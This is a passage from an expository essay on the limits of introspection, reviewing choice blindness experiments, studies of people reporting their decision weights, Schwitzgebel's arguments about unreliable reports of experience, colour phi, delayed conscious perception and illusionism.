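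Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Their prediction that 36% of people would describe the method correctly was almost exactly right. So the experts mainly underestimated how well people know what mattered to them.

### Deciders against observers

In the other two studies, Morris and colleagues made the kind of comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. They showed each observer all the choices one original participant had made and asked what weights and method that person had used. Observers should do about as well as the participants if people learn their own reasons by watching what they choose and applying common-sense psychology, but worse if people have some further source of information about themselves.

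The deciders' average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, with the observers averaging about 0.63 and 0.32. The deciders were also more likely to describe their method correctly. Lack of effort by the observers is unlikely to explain these differences, because only they received extra money for accuracy. It was also harder for the deciders to outperform the observers in this test than in Nisbett and Bellows's, where the observers had only a brief description to go on.

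Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that people's reports about such processes would generally be no more accurate than observers' predictions, and for these choices they were wrong. But they had allowed for exceptions when people privately know what they were attending to or intending. Someone who spent the session looking at the row for size, or who decided early on to take the bigger home every time, knows something important that an observer can only guess. Carruthers could say much the same, since he thinks people interpret themselves with the help of inner speech and images that nobody else can observe. The deciders' advantage is good evidence that they had private information, but weaker evidence that they used it without inference.

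Some of that information may not have come from the choices. A participant might remember house-hunting, or know that they would hate a small home. Two findings by Morris and colleagues count against this explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the decider demographically. The second finding is fairly weak evidence, because two people of the same age, race and gender can want quite different homes. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a more direct check, asking people for their weights before they see any options. If those answers were just as accurate, there would be little reason to think people had observed themselves choosing.

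The set-up also made awareness easier than it often is. The table named every attribute, whereas a person looking round a real flat might respond to its smell or the light without thinking of either as a consideration. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. Participants rated only the attributes in the table, so the ratings could not show whether they were aware of any other influence, such as an option's position. People may therefore be good at reporting how much they cared about features they deliberately compared, and still miss the sort of influence that Nisbett and Wilson looked for.

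Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would combine the two kinds of influence. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes, in ways that are hard to predict. If people who saw such cues could report how their weights had changed, common-sense psychology and memories of earlier choices would not easily explain that ability.

Participants' accuracy in saying how they had chosen ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. To look for traits that might explain the differences, the researchers tested attention and reasoning, and used questionnaires to ask participants how much they reflect on themselves and how much insight they have. None of these measures, including self-rated insight, reliably predicted accuracy. Each person's score depended on only nine attributes and so was rather noisy, which could have hidden a weak relationship.

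## Choice blindness: defending a choice one did not make

Morris and colleagues had to estimate what mattered to people before they could judge whether people reported it correctly. Experiments on choice blindness avoid this difficulty. The experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for one they rejected, then asks why they chose it. The person never chose that option, so no answer can describe what led them to choose it.

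### The swapped faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) first reported the effect in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to give the participant the face they had rejected.

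The researchers excluded two people who had seen how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants showed signs of noticing only 46 of these (13%) at the time. They had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Unlimited time helped, but even with it, people choosing between dissimilar faces immediately noticed no more than 27% of the swaps.

Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, ending with whether there had been anything strange about the pictures. They then described an imaginary experiment with secret swaps to people who had shown no suspicion. Of the participants who never noticed a swap, 84% said that they would notice one in such an experiment. Finally, the researchers explained the trick, and anyone who said they had noticed something like it could pick out the suspicious photographs. Even counting these late reports, including those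 from people who also picked unswapped photographs, participants detected at most 26% of the swaps.

Raters scored people's explanations for certainty, detail and emotion without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between swapped and real choices. After a swap, people were no more likely to laugh or to say that they had no reason for their choice. They did question their own motives more often, but in only 5% of these explanations.

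Some explanations mentioned features that only the swapped face had. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman but was shown a dark-haired one might say they chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations fit only the original choice, as when someone shown a solemn woman praised her smile. Many were too general to assign to either face.

Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, the likeness between the two sets of explanations casts doubt even on those people gave for choices they had made, and confabulation might be the norm. The likeness is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the explanations averaged fewer than 40 characters, which leaves little room for differences. People were also holding a photograph while they spoke, and could have described what they saw in it whether or not they remembered their reasons. In *How something can be said about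 telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) compared a second group's explanations more closely, looking at how often particular words occurred, and again found very few differences. This makes it less likely that the first comparison was too crude to detect differences, but the second group was also looking at a photograph while speaking.

### Jam, tea and politics

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, set up a tasting stall in a Swedish supermarket. Each of 180 shoppers compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle. An experimenter could turn both jars over before shoppers sampled their choice a second time, so that they got the jam or tea they had liked less.

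Shoppers objected at once in about 14% of the swapped trials. In another 6% or 7%, they said at the end that they had noticed, and in about 12% they remarked that the second sample was somehow different, perhaps stronger or sweeter, without realising it was the other product. If all three responses count as detection, shoppers detected about a third of the swaps overall, and fewer than half even for the most dissimilar pairs, such as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam.

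Hall and colleagues considered whether shoppers had noticed the switch and kept quiet. They thought this unlikely, partly because shoppers had no reason to be embarrassed about saying that a second spoonful tasted different. They also revealed the switch before asking directly about it, so any pressure should have pushed shoppers to claim they had noticed. This argument is fairly strong. Shoppers who had accepted a swap were also as confident in their choice as those who had received what they chose, but this is weaker evidence because someone playing along could have given a high rating to keep up the pretence.

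Shoppers did not detect more swaps when they had something at stake. Half of them knew they would take home the product they chose as a gift. With tea, this group detected only 20% of the swaps, compared with 46% among shoppers who weren't getting a gift. With jam, the gift made no detectable difference.

People also defend political opinions opposite to those they have just given. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019) asked 118 people to fill in a survey of political attitudes and then explain some of their answers. The researchers had changed three of these answers to the opposite position. People were more likely to correct a change if their original answer had been extreme. Political awareness and liking for hard thinking did not predict whether they would correct one.

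A swap can even change later preferences. According to *Choice Blindness*, a summary by the Lund University researchers, people who receive a face they rejected come to prefer it in later choices. This is better evidence that choosing affects liking than the usual experiments provide. In those, people rate some paintings, choose between two with similar ratings, and then rate them all again, and their ratings of the chosen painting go up. But *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) cites an experiment by Chen and Risen that found a similar rise when people gave both sets of ratings before choosing. The choice could not have caused that rise, so the usual result may show only that people already liked the chosen painting slightly more. In the face experiments, existing preferences should work against the effect, because people come to like the face they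 turned down.

We might expect this if people learn what they like partly from what they seem to have chosen. A simpler explanation is that they have just spent time looking for good things to say about the face.

### Noticing and keeping quiet

All these experiments mainly measure what people say. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice more swaps than they mention, known as covert detection. In their first experiment, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one in each pair they thought had the higher rating in a photography contest. After 16 of these choices, a single photograph appeared for five seconds before the person explained the choice, and in eight of those cases it was the photograph they had not chosen. At the end, the researchers explained the swaps and asked everyone to pick out the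 swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. A second experiment with 23 people used black-and-white faces like those in the original study.

| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people reported at once | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps that people identified afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unreported swaps that people identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Reported swaps that people identified afterwards | 86% | 53% |
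| Other pairs that people wrongly identified as swapped | 3% | 9% |

In an experiment with photographs, people later identified most of the swaps they had not reported at the time. Ten of the 41 participants reported no swaps during the experiment, but afterwards they identified about as many as everyone else. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Of 13 people who had reported only some swaps, 11 said they had sometimes kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

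Someone who identifies a swap later may not have noticed it at the time, as Grassi and colleagues acknowledge. On seeing both photographs again, they might remember praising the picture of the harbour, find that they much prefer the one of the mountain, and infer that there was a swap. But before explaining the swaps, the researchers asked whether anything had been special about the experiment, and 30 of the 41 people mentioned the changes. Only four gave an answer that left them out. Some people had also mentioned earlier swaps during the experiment. One remarked that this was "the second time I've seen a picture that I did not select". Covert detection was almost certainly common in this experiment.

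Eight of the ten people who never mentioned a swap said that they had made up reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. If they knew that it was the wrong picture, they were going along with what they took to be the task, not confabulating, because people who confabulate believe what they say.

Others may have changed their minds. Someone who finds two pictures equally attractive can accept either and honestly say what is good about it. Grassi and colleagues suggest that this, together with fading memories, may explain why some studies report later changes in preference. They say other studies have not found these changes.

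### Whether the original result survives

The results for faces are less clear. People later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. But they also failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had reported, so the memory test misses many swaps that people noticed. They wrongly identified 9% of the unswapped pairs as swapped.

A rough calculation can correct for both problems. Suppose people remember a swap they noticed silently as often as one they mentioned, and pick one they never noticed as often as an unswapped pair. If *p* is the share of unreported swaps that they noticed, then:

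0.29 = 0.53*p* + 0.09(1 − *p*)

This makes *p* a little under a half. The same calculation for photographs gives about 96%. Both assumptions are doubtful. Mentioning a swap probably makes it easier to remember, in which case the true share is higher. If people worked out afterwards which pairs must have been swapped, the true share is lower. So the results for faces are compatible with a great deal of covert detection, but also with many swaps going unnoticed.

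The original experiment also differed from this one in ways that should have made people less likely to notice the swaps. Grassi and colleagues gave each person eight swaps, compared with three in the original study, and people reported more of them as the experiment went on. Only ten of the 41 spoke up at the first swap of the photographs. In the original study, the experimenter also slid the photograph across the table and the participant picked it up, so doubting it would have meant suspecting either their own memory or the experimenter. Grassi and colleagues point out that people may be reluctant to accuse an experimenter of trickery. The card trick could therefore have led more people to miss the swaps, and more to notice them but say nothing.

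The interviews in the original study are evidence that silence is not the whole explanation. Once the researchers had revealed the trick, people had little reason to hide that they had noticed, yet the total rose only to 26%. In the new experiments, everyone who answered the question claimed to have noticed. Politeness alone cannot explain such a large difference, though poor memory for unfamiliar faces may explain some of it. The answers to the question about an imaginary experiment are further evidence. People who had secretly noticed a swap could have said so when the researchers described one, but most of those who never reported any said only that they *would* notice.

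The 2005 finding partly stands. When people choose quickly between strangers' faces, they often fail to notice that they have received the wrong one, or lose track of it within minutes. But the 87% of swaps that participants let pass without comment is an upper limit on how often this happened, and a poor guide to choices people care about. In a study cited by Grassi and colleagues, children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps.

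### What wider pupils show

Grassi and colleagues also measured people's pupils while the picture was on the screen, before they had to speak. Pupils tend to widen when people are surprised or alert. In both experiments, pupils widened more after a swap than when the right picture appeared, even when people didn't report the swap. The researchers treat this as objective evidence of covert detection.

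The wider pupils are good evidence that people's brains registered something unusual, but it is less clear that the people themselves noticed. An earlier eye-tracking study by Pärnamets and others also found wider pupils on unreported swaps, and they suggested that the cause was extra mental effort without awareness of the change. Grassi and colleagues reply that their own participants could often identify such swaps afterwards. That is a reasonable answer for the photographs, but it means that the evidence of noticing comes mainly from the memory test, not the pupils.

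The swaps that people neither reported nor later identified are a harder test. Only 16 of these swaps with photographs had usable recordings, and the pupil widening was too small to distinguish from chance. With faces, pupils clearly widened even on these swaps. This could mean that people consciously noticed the swaps but forgot them by the end of the session, or that pupils can widen without conscious noticing. The measurements distinguished swaps from normal trials about 61% to 65% of the time, but they did not predict which swaps people would report.

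A swap also always shows people a picture they liked less. The researchers matched the pictures for brightness, but some of the widening could be a response to seeing a less attractive picture. Showing people the pictures they rejected, correctly labelled as rejected, would help separate this response from surprise.

### Trusting the experimenter

Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) found in an online study, *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, that people sometimes accepted options they had not chosen even when asked to look out for swaps. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues had "no doubt" that most people given such a warning would spot the swaps immediately. The people in the 2022 study had no obvious reason, such as politeness, to keep quiet about a swap they noticed, so covert detection is unlikely to explain all such cases.

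Vogel and colleagues sketch an explanation in terms of Bayes's rule. People weigh their sense that something is wrong against their belief that the experimenter is giving them what they chose. Suppose a woman picks up a photograph and feels that it is the wrong one, and that she is 50 times as likely to feel this if it really is wrong. If she thinks that only one photograph in a thousand is wrong, the probability of a swap is still only about 5%, and she should conclude that she has misremembered. If she knows that one in five is wrong, the same feeling makes the probability about 93%. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

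This also fits a finding in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, participants reported more swaps when hints suggested that the experimenter was incompetent rather than competent. They may have taken their own doubts more seriously, as the Bayesian explanation suggests, or merely found it easier to point out a mistake to someone who seemed to make many.

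The Bayesian explanation makes the distinction between noticing and not noticing less clear. The woman in the example has a feeling that would have revealed the swap, but she explains it away. If a researcher later asked whether she had noticed anything odd, she could reasonably answer either yes or no.

### Guided recall

Claire Petitmengin, who devised the exercise with the word "elephant" that Kriegel uses, thinks that people can learn much more about their choices if someone helps them remember. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the face experiment with 30 students. The experimenter gave each student three wrong photographs, but ended the experiment if the student noticed a swap. The experimenter left one of the swapped photographs face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them turn it over.

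The interviewer asked the student to return in imagination to the moment when the pictures appeared, recall the interviewer's voice and what the student had seen, and describe what happened next. The interviewer kept asking for finer detail, such as whether a student who mentioned looking at the eyes had also seen the rest of the face. The interviewer never asked why the student had chosen the face, and whenever the student began to justify the choice, the interviewer brought them back to the moment of choosing.

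Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after an interview, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) without one. They caught 32% of the swaps as soon as they saw the photograph, compared with 10% without an interview. They reported the other swaps they had detected when the researchers asked at the end. We would normally expect people to remember a face less well after half an hour than after two seconds, so the interview made a considerable difference.

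Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes through particular acts of recall and attention. The students did describe those processes more fully. Some said they had mentally laid one face over the other like tracing paper, and others said they had imagined saying hello to the woman. But catching a swap requires only a memory of the face. The interviewer repeatedly asked students to picture the faces again, which helps keep the faces in memory whether or not the rest of the description is accurate. The researchers attribute the extra detections to this repeated recall. They argue that the detections also support the descriptions of the choice, since both relied on memory of the same moment. The detections do offer some support, but someone can remember a face correctly and still be wrong about how they compared it with another.

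A useful control would be an interview of the same length in which students recalled the faces but said nothing about choosing. If these students caught just as many swaps, the questions about the process would not have improved detection. Eye-tracking, which the researchers mention as a possible check, could directly test some of the descriptions, such as a student's report of going back and forth between the faces.

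The interviewer also knew which photographs were wrong. The researchers checked that the interviewer had not mentioned features of the faces, and they argue that the interviewer's wish for students to succeed was harmless because the purpose was to help them remember. But an interviewer who wants students to succeed could prompt them more persistently or give hints by tone of voice. The experiment shows that people can remember far more about a choice than they normally use when explaining it, but not how much they can learn about the process that produced the choice.

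### Swapped text

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice swaps of written text. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from AI systems and chose the better reply. Four times, the next page showed them the reply they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Wu notes that people in an earlier study of moral attitudes, who presumably started with firmer opinions, caught between a third and a half of the swaps.

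Wu then compared each justification with the two replies:

- 69 of the 200 matched the reply that the person had originally chosen.
- 42 matched the reply on the page.
- 71 were too vague to match either.
- 18 objected to the swap.

In one of the 42 cases, a person chose a reply explaining that the name "morning star" came from the planet Venus. The page then showed a confused reply that treated Lucifer as a planet. The person praised the confused reply as "specific and accurate" and cited a detail that appeared only in that reply.

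The 69 justifications that matched the original choice did not fit the text in front of the participants. Some participants may have noticed the swap and defended their real choice anyway. Others may have written a reason they already had in mind, without rereading the reply. Either way, their explanations drew on something they remembered from choosing. This doesn't prove that the reasons they gave had caused their choices, but it is evidence against the idea that people simply invent reasons for whatever is in front of them.

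In all, 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected during the task but described what had happened in a questionnaire afterwards. So here too, some people who didn't object had probably noticed the swaps, although the other 60% gave no sign of it. The numbers also depend on how Wu classified the answers. Language models did most of this classification, and they counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly said that the reply was not the one they had selected, not if they only criticised its quality.

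Wu also told fifteen language models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Many caught nearly every false claim, but four accepted these claims much more often when the reasoning they had given for their choice was removed. Detecting a swap can depend on reading a record of the earlier choice, so it doesn't by itself show direct access to that choice.

### Memory, reasons and experience

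Suppose the host replaces the guest's red cup with the blue one while the guest is looking away. The guest picks it up and says, "I chose this one because blue is so restful." The guest is wrong about which cup they chose and why they chose it, although the cup does look blue to them.

The first mistake concerns memory, because to catch a swap people have to remember what they chose and compare it with what they receive. They could have been directly aware of their preference when they chose, then forgotten it or failed to use it a few seconds later. If Vogel and colleagues are right, people work out what they chose by combining an uncertain memory with the evidence in front of them and their trust in the experimenter. Knowledge of even a very recent choice would then be partly inferential, but this would not explain how people know what they are experiencing now.

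The second mistake concerns reasons. The clearest cases are people who cite a feature that only the swapped-in option has, and who still deny noticing the swap after hearing about the trick. Unless these people changed their minds, they sincerely gave a reason that could not have influenced their choice, and nothing seemed wrong to them. This supports Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people can infer a plausible reason and still feel that they are reporting their actual one. It doesn't show how often people explain their real choices this way. Someone may know their reason when they see the photograph they chose, and describe the picture in front of them only when the wrong one has displaced the memory. Justifications like the 69 in Wu's experiment suggest that people sometimes do carry a reason over from the moment of choosing.

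Neither mistake has to involve an error about experience. A man who says he chose a woman for her dark hair is looking at dark hair, and may well like it. He is wrong about the past, but he describes the photograph in his hand correctly. The jam and tea experiment comes closest to separating a mistake about the past from a mistake about experience. About one swapped sample in eight seemed different to the shopper the second time, although the shopper still believed it was the product they had chosen. If people worked out what they were tasting or smelling from what they believed was in the jar, these shoppers should have said nothing had changed. Most of the others mentioned no difference. They may have had the same experience as before, or a different one that they failed to compare with the first, and Hall and colleagues did not ask them to describe the two samples separately.

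## Whether errors about reasons extend to errors about experience

Confabulation and choice blindness reveal mistakes about what people chose and why. Someone who thinks that people also infer their current experience can try to build on those mistakes:

1. People sometimes give false reasons for their behaviour, sincerely and without noticing anything wrong.
2. The faculty that produces these reasons also produces reports of current experience.
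3. So reports of current experience come from inference too.

The argument assumes that the faculty works the same way on both tasks, which it might not. A witness can describe a car well and still guess badly about why it stopped. The second premise is a bigger problem, because the best-known sceptics about reasons don't accept it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people know their sensations with near certainty, and Carruthers exempts perception and imagery from self-interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection points out that one could even deny that mistakes about causes are failures of introspection. If people learn about their experience by a different and more trustworthy process, perhaps only that process should be called introspection.

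Carruthers extends the argument from reasons to judgments. Suppose a shopper explains her choice of stockings by saying, "I thought this pair was the softest." She may be wrong that softness determined her choice, and Carruthers thinks she may also be wrong that she ever judged the pair to be the softest. But if she says that the last pair *felt* softer, the experiment gives no reason to doubt her. Although the pairs were identical, the last could feel different to someone who had just handled three others. The second premise therefore needs support from cases in which people describe their experience itself.

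### Mistakes about current experience

Schwitzgebel (2007) agrees in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that not knowing why you chose a pair of socks is very different from misjudging how the socks look to you, but he argues that people are bad at judging both their reasons and their experience. In his view, most people make gross mistakes about their current experience even when calm, attentive and in no hurry.

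One of Schwitzgebel's examples is emotion. His wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely reflects, finds no anger, and is wrong. He says he usually is wrong in these cases, because she reads his face better than he introspects. Perhaps he is angry without feeling it, or feels it but calls it something else. He doubts that these explanations cover every such case, but he has no independent way to show that the feeling was there.

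Schwitzgebel also describes a 2002 summer seminar in Santa Cruz, where professional philosophers spent a week discussing whether thinking has an experiential character beyond the images and feelings that accompany it. At the end, 17 said that it does and eight said that it doesn't, though they all had a week of their own thinking to draw on. Schwitzgebel has similar trouble with his own imagery. He isn't always sure whether he is saying words silently to himself or thinking without words, or whether inner speaking differs from inner hearing.

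Schwitzgebel's most persuasive case concerns visual clarity. Most people he asks think they clearly see a fairly wide area of a desk at any one moment, perhaps a square foot. But sharp vision covers only one or two degrees, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. They could still be right about their experience, since the brain might use background knowledge to fill in the rest. So Schwitzgebel asks them to let their eyes wander over a book cover while they attend to how the parts they aren't looking at appear. Most eventually say, to their surprise, that clarity falls off within a few degrees and that they had been mistaken. Either their first report or their revised one is wrong, so careful people have made a large error about something they experience all day.

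Everyone could be right if their experiences really differ, but Schwitzgebel finds this hard to believe of people whose eyes and behaviour are so alike. Introspection might also change the experience, so that the desk looks clear to people until they try the exercise. But then those who change their minds described their experience correctly both times, and their only error was to think that they had made a mistake.

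The disagreement about thinking is weaker evidence, because the two sides may have been classifying the same experiences differently. Schwitzgebel replies that the temptation to treat the dispute as verbal fades when he introspects, but this reply relies on introspection, which he argues is unreliable. Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, distinguish being aware *of* an experience from being aware *that* it is of a certain kind, and warn that arguments from unreliability may confuse the two. Everyone in the seminar could have been aware of their experiences while disagreeing about what kind they were.

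Schwitzgebel concedes that people can hardly go far wrong about a vivid pain, or about a single bright colour in the centre of their vision. The guest's experience of the red cup is one such case. Schwitzgebel complains that relying only on cases like these "rigs the game". The complaint is fair against the claim that introspection is generally reliable, but it has less force against Gertler, who claims only that some introspective knowledge comes from acquaintance.

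### Evidence that people get it right

Because researchers depend on people's reports, accuracy is as hard to demonstrate as error. Sometimes, though, they can compare a report with behaviour. The Stanford entry describes a 1978 study by Hamilton and Sanford, in which people judged whether pairs of letters such as M and O were in alphabetical order, then described how they had decided. Their answers took longer the more letters they reported running through in their heads, but were quick when they said they had just known, however far apart the letters were. It is simpler to suppose that they remembered what they had done. They could perhaps have inferred a longer run-through from a longer delay, but the differences in time were small.

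Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, argue that researchers have exaggerated other apparent failures by giving people too few answers to choose from. People with blindsight may deny seeing anything when the only choices are "seen" and "unseen", but report a weak experience on a four-point scale. Their original answer then reflects where they drew the line between the two choices, not a mistake about what they experienced. But Kim and Chong are mainly concerned with aspects of consciousness that measurably affect what people can do, and it is hard to think of a task that would have settled the vote in Santa Cruz.

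The philosopher Peels objects that some of the experiments critics cite don't concern introspection, or fail to show that it is unreliable. Someone who misses a change in a picture, for example, is wrong about the picture. The objection is right about such cases, but it doesn't apply to Schwitzgebel's example of the desk, because his subjects know what is on the desk and disagree only about how it looks.

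### Colour phi

People may also be wrong about an experience that ended a fraction of a second ago. In one display, a red spot flashes on a screen, and about a fifth of a second later a green spot flashes a short distance away. Neither spot moves. People report a single spot that starts to move and abruptly turns from red to green about halfway. The psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau published this effect, known as colour phi, in 1976. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had asked them what would happen to the colour in the familiar illusion of motion that makes films possible. Their observers could even show with a pointer where the colour had changed. (According to *The color phi phenomenon*, people can also see a mix of the two colours.)

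A person who sees the display for the first time can't know where the second spot will appear or what colour it will be. The brain therefore can't produce the change to green until the green light has reached the eye. Yet people report that the spot turned green before it reached the second position.

*Retrospective Inference as a Form of Bounded Rationality* explains the effect as an inference about the past. Let s₁ be what is on the screen at one moment and o₁ the signal the brain receives from it. At first the brain can estimate only P(s₁|o₁). When a later signal o₂ arrives, it can revise the estimate to P(s₁|o₁, o₂). Objects in the world move more often than they vanish and reappear in another colour, so the green flash makes it more likely that something was already moving toward that spot. On this account, the brain revises its estimate only for a limited time.

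This explains why people report a moving spot, but does not settle when, if ever, they experienced the motion. *Time and the Observer* (Dennett and Kinsbourne, 1992) describes two possibilities.

In the first, the person experiences a stationary red spot and then a stationary green one. Almost at once, the brain replaces the memory of both with a memory of one moving spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this revision of memory "Orwellian", after the ministry in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that rewrites history.

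In the second explanation, the brain delays the experience of the red spot until it has registered the green one and added the motion between them. The person has a single experience, of a moving spot, and remembers it correctly. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this "Stalinesque" because the brain stages the event in advance, like a show trial.

Timing people's responses can't decide between the two accounts. Suppose people are asked to press a button as soon as they experience the red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect them to press equally fast whether or not a green spot follows, and too fast to have waited for it. This result would fit the view that people experienced the red spot on its own and then forgot. It would also fit the view that experience is delayed, because the brain could have detected the red spot unconsciously and started the button press before the person experienced anything.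 The person can't settle the matter either, because on either account they would have the same memory and the same conviction.

Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the choice between the two is "a difference that makes no difference". They think it seems real only because people imagine a place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious, which they call the Cartesian Theater. If no such place exists, there is no exact moment of becoming conscious for the revision to come before or after. On their alternative, the Multiple Drafts model, many parts of the brain continually revise their contents in parallel, and no single version is the true record of what the person experienced.

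The last step is open to challenge, because one account could be true even if nobody can tell which. A defender of acquaintance can insist that the red spot either appeared to the person on its own or did not, even if no trace remains. Researchers might also learn from easier cases which brain activity accompanies experience, and then check whether that activity occurred before the green flash. Dennett and Kinsbourne would reply that the easier cases rest on reports too, and that every report comes after some opportunity for revision. This reply is stronger for events a fifth of a second apart than for events a minute apart, and Dennett and Kinsbourne accept that the distinction works perfectly well over longer times.

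### How long revision can last

Whether the brain could plausibly delay experience in case something changes depends partly on how long the delay would be. Michel (2020) notes that many effects of later events on the perception of earlier ones span only 100 to 150 milliseconds. He doesn't find a delay of this size hard to believe, since signals already take 50 or 60 milliseconds to get from the eye to the visual cortex. Some effects span much longer intervals and would require a longer delay.

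Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, showed people a vertical line, followed by pairs of lines further and further out on either side. This looks like two streams of lines moving apart. If the lower half of the first line sits slightly to the right of the upper half, the later lines seem to have the same offset, although they are straight. When a later line had the opposite offset, people couldn't report the two offsets separately, even when they knew about both and were trying to report only the first. No one could do so when the second offset came 290 milliseconds after the first, and about half the participants still couldn't at 450 milliseconds. By 570 milliseconds, the offsets no longer combined.

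An offset at 330 milliseconds combined with one at the start but not with one at 490 milliseconds, even though that one was much closer in time. Closeness in time therefore did not explain which offsets combined. The brain seems to divide the stream into windows and settle what happened in each window as a whole. Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig conclude in *All in Good Time* (2020) that long periods of unconscious processing come before separate moments of conscious perception, which is a version of delayed experience.

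In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalp to look for the two stages. Roughly 200 milliseconds after an offset appeared, a pattern at the back of the head carried information about when it had occurred, although people could not perceive that timing. A second pattern, further forward, emerged about 400 to 600 milliseconds after the stream began and accompanied the combined result that people reported. They propose that the change from the first pattern to the second marks the shift from unconscious processing to a conscious percept.

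The recordings show that the brain registers separate events and later combines them, but they don't show that the first stage is unconscious. The evidence that it is unconscious is that people can't report the individual offsets afterwards, which would also be true if they had experienced each one and immediately forgotten it. Michel and Doerig's argument in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness* has the same problem. It uses long-lasting effects against theories that locate consciousness in sensory areas of the brain, but a supporter of those theories could say that people were briefly conscious of each offset. So the newer experiments have extended the period of revision to almost half a second without refuting Dennett and Kinsbourne. They do make it harder to believe that experience is delayed, since people can do a good deal in half a second, and a driver might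 brake before experiencing the brake lights ahead.

When a window contains two opposite offsets, the brain apparently selects one of them, as it selects one image in binocular rivalry. Researchers had also been mistaken about what people experience here. They had assumed that the offsets cancel out, because people who had to answer "left" or "right" chose each about half the time. *Evidence for winner-take-all dynamics in long-lasting visual integration* (Holdsworth, Menétrey and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people used a mouse to reproduce what they saw. They did not set the line straight more often, but reproduced an offset to one side or the other, about as large as when there was only one.

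A later event can help people become aware of something they would otherwise have missed. Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026), in *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, flashed a written word, such as "hedgehog", for at most 48 milliseconds between strings of symbols that made it hard to see. They played a spoken word 215 milliseconds after the written word disappeared. If the spoken word was related, such as "porcupine", people were better at saying whether there had been a written word and what it was. But they could not report its visual features, such as whether it was in capitals.

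Rimsky Robert and colleagues think that the spoken word brought the written word's meaning to consciousness after its visual details had been lost. An inferentialist might instead suggest that people inferred from the meaning that they must have seen a word. Guessing alone would not make them better at telling trials with a written word from trials without one, so the brain must have kept some trace of the word. The experiment doesn't show whether they experienced that trace or only drew a conclusion from it.

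### Illusionism and the "no gap" reply

A defender of direct awareness may say that none of this matters, because an experience just is how things seem to a person. If it seemed to someone that a moving spot changed colour, that was their experience. Schwitzgebel's objection that "seems" has two meanings applies here. In his example, someone looks at a perfect cross and is told that it may produce an illusion in which one line looks longer than the other. They may hesitate over whether it does, change their mind, or report a slight illusion only because they expected one. They know that the lines are equal, so any uncertainty must be about how the lines look.

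Colour phi adds a difficulty about time. It seems to the person *now* that the spot moved, but the reply doesn't establish whether it seemed so a third of a second ago. Dennett thinks there is nothing more to ask once we know what the person is inclined to judge. He rejects what *The Logic of Appearance* calls "the seeming of seeming", an extra layer of appearance behind the judgment.

Dennett's view is an early form of illusionism, which the British philosopher Keith Frankish later named and defended. Illusionists accept that people see colours and suffer pain, but deny that these states have the special qualities people find in them when they introspect. Philosophers call these qualities qualia. Dennett attacked a version in which they are private, impossible to describe, independent of everything else, and immediately known to the person who has them. Illusionists hold that introspection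 misrepresents experience as having these qualities, and that a theory of consciousness has to explain why it does so rather than explain the qualities themselves.

The usual objection to illusionism is that an illusion is itself an experience, so illusionists rely on what they deny. With pain, there seems to be no gap between appearance and reality. If it appears to someone that they are in agony, they are in agony, and telling them that the awfulness is an illusion changes nothing. The American philosopher John Searle pressed this point against Dennett.

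Illusionists answer that an illusion requires only a misrepresentation. A map can show an island that doesn't exist. Similarly, a brain could represent its own states as having an indescribable inner glow that none of them has. The person would then judge that there was a glow, marvel at it and write books about it. Critics who insist that the glow must at least *appear* are using "appear" to mean that the person has an experience with that quality, which is the point in dispute.

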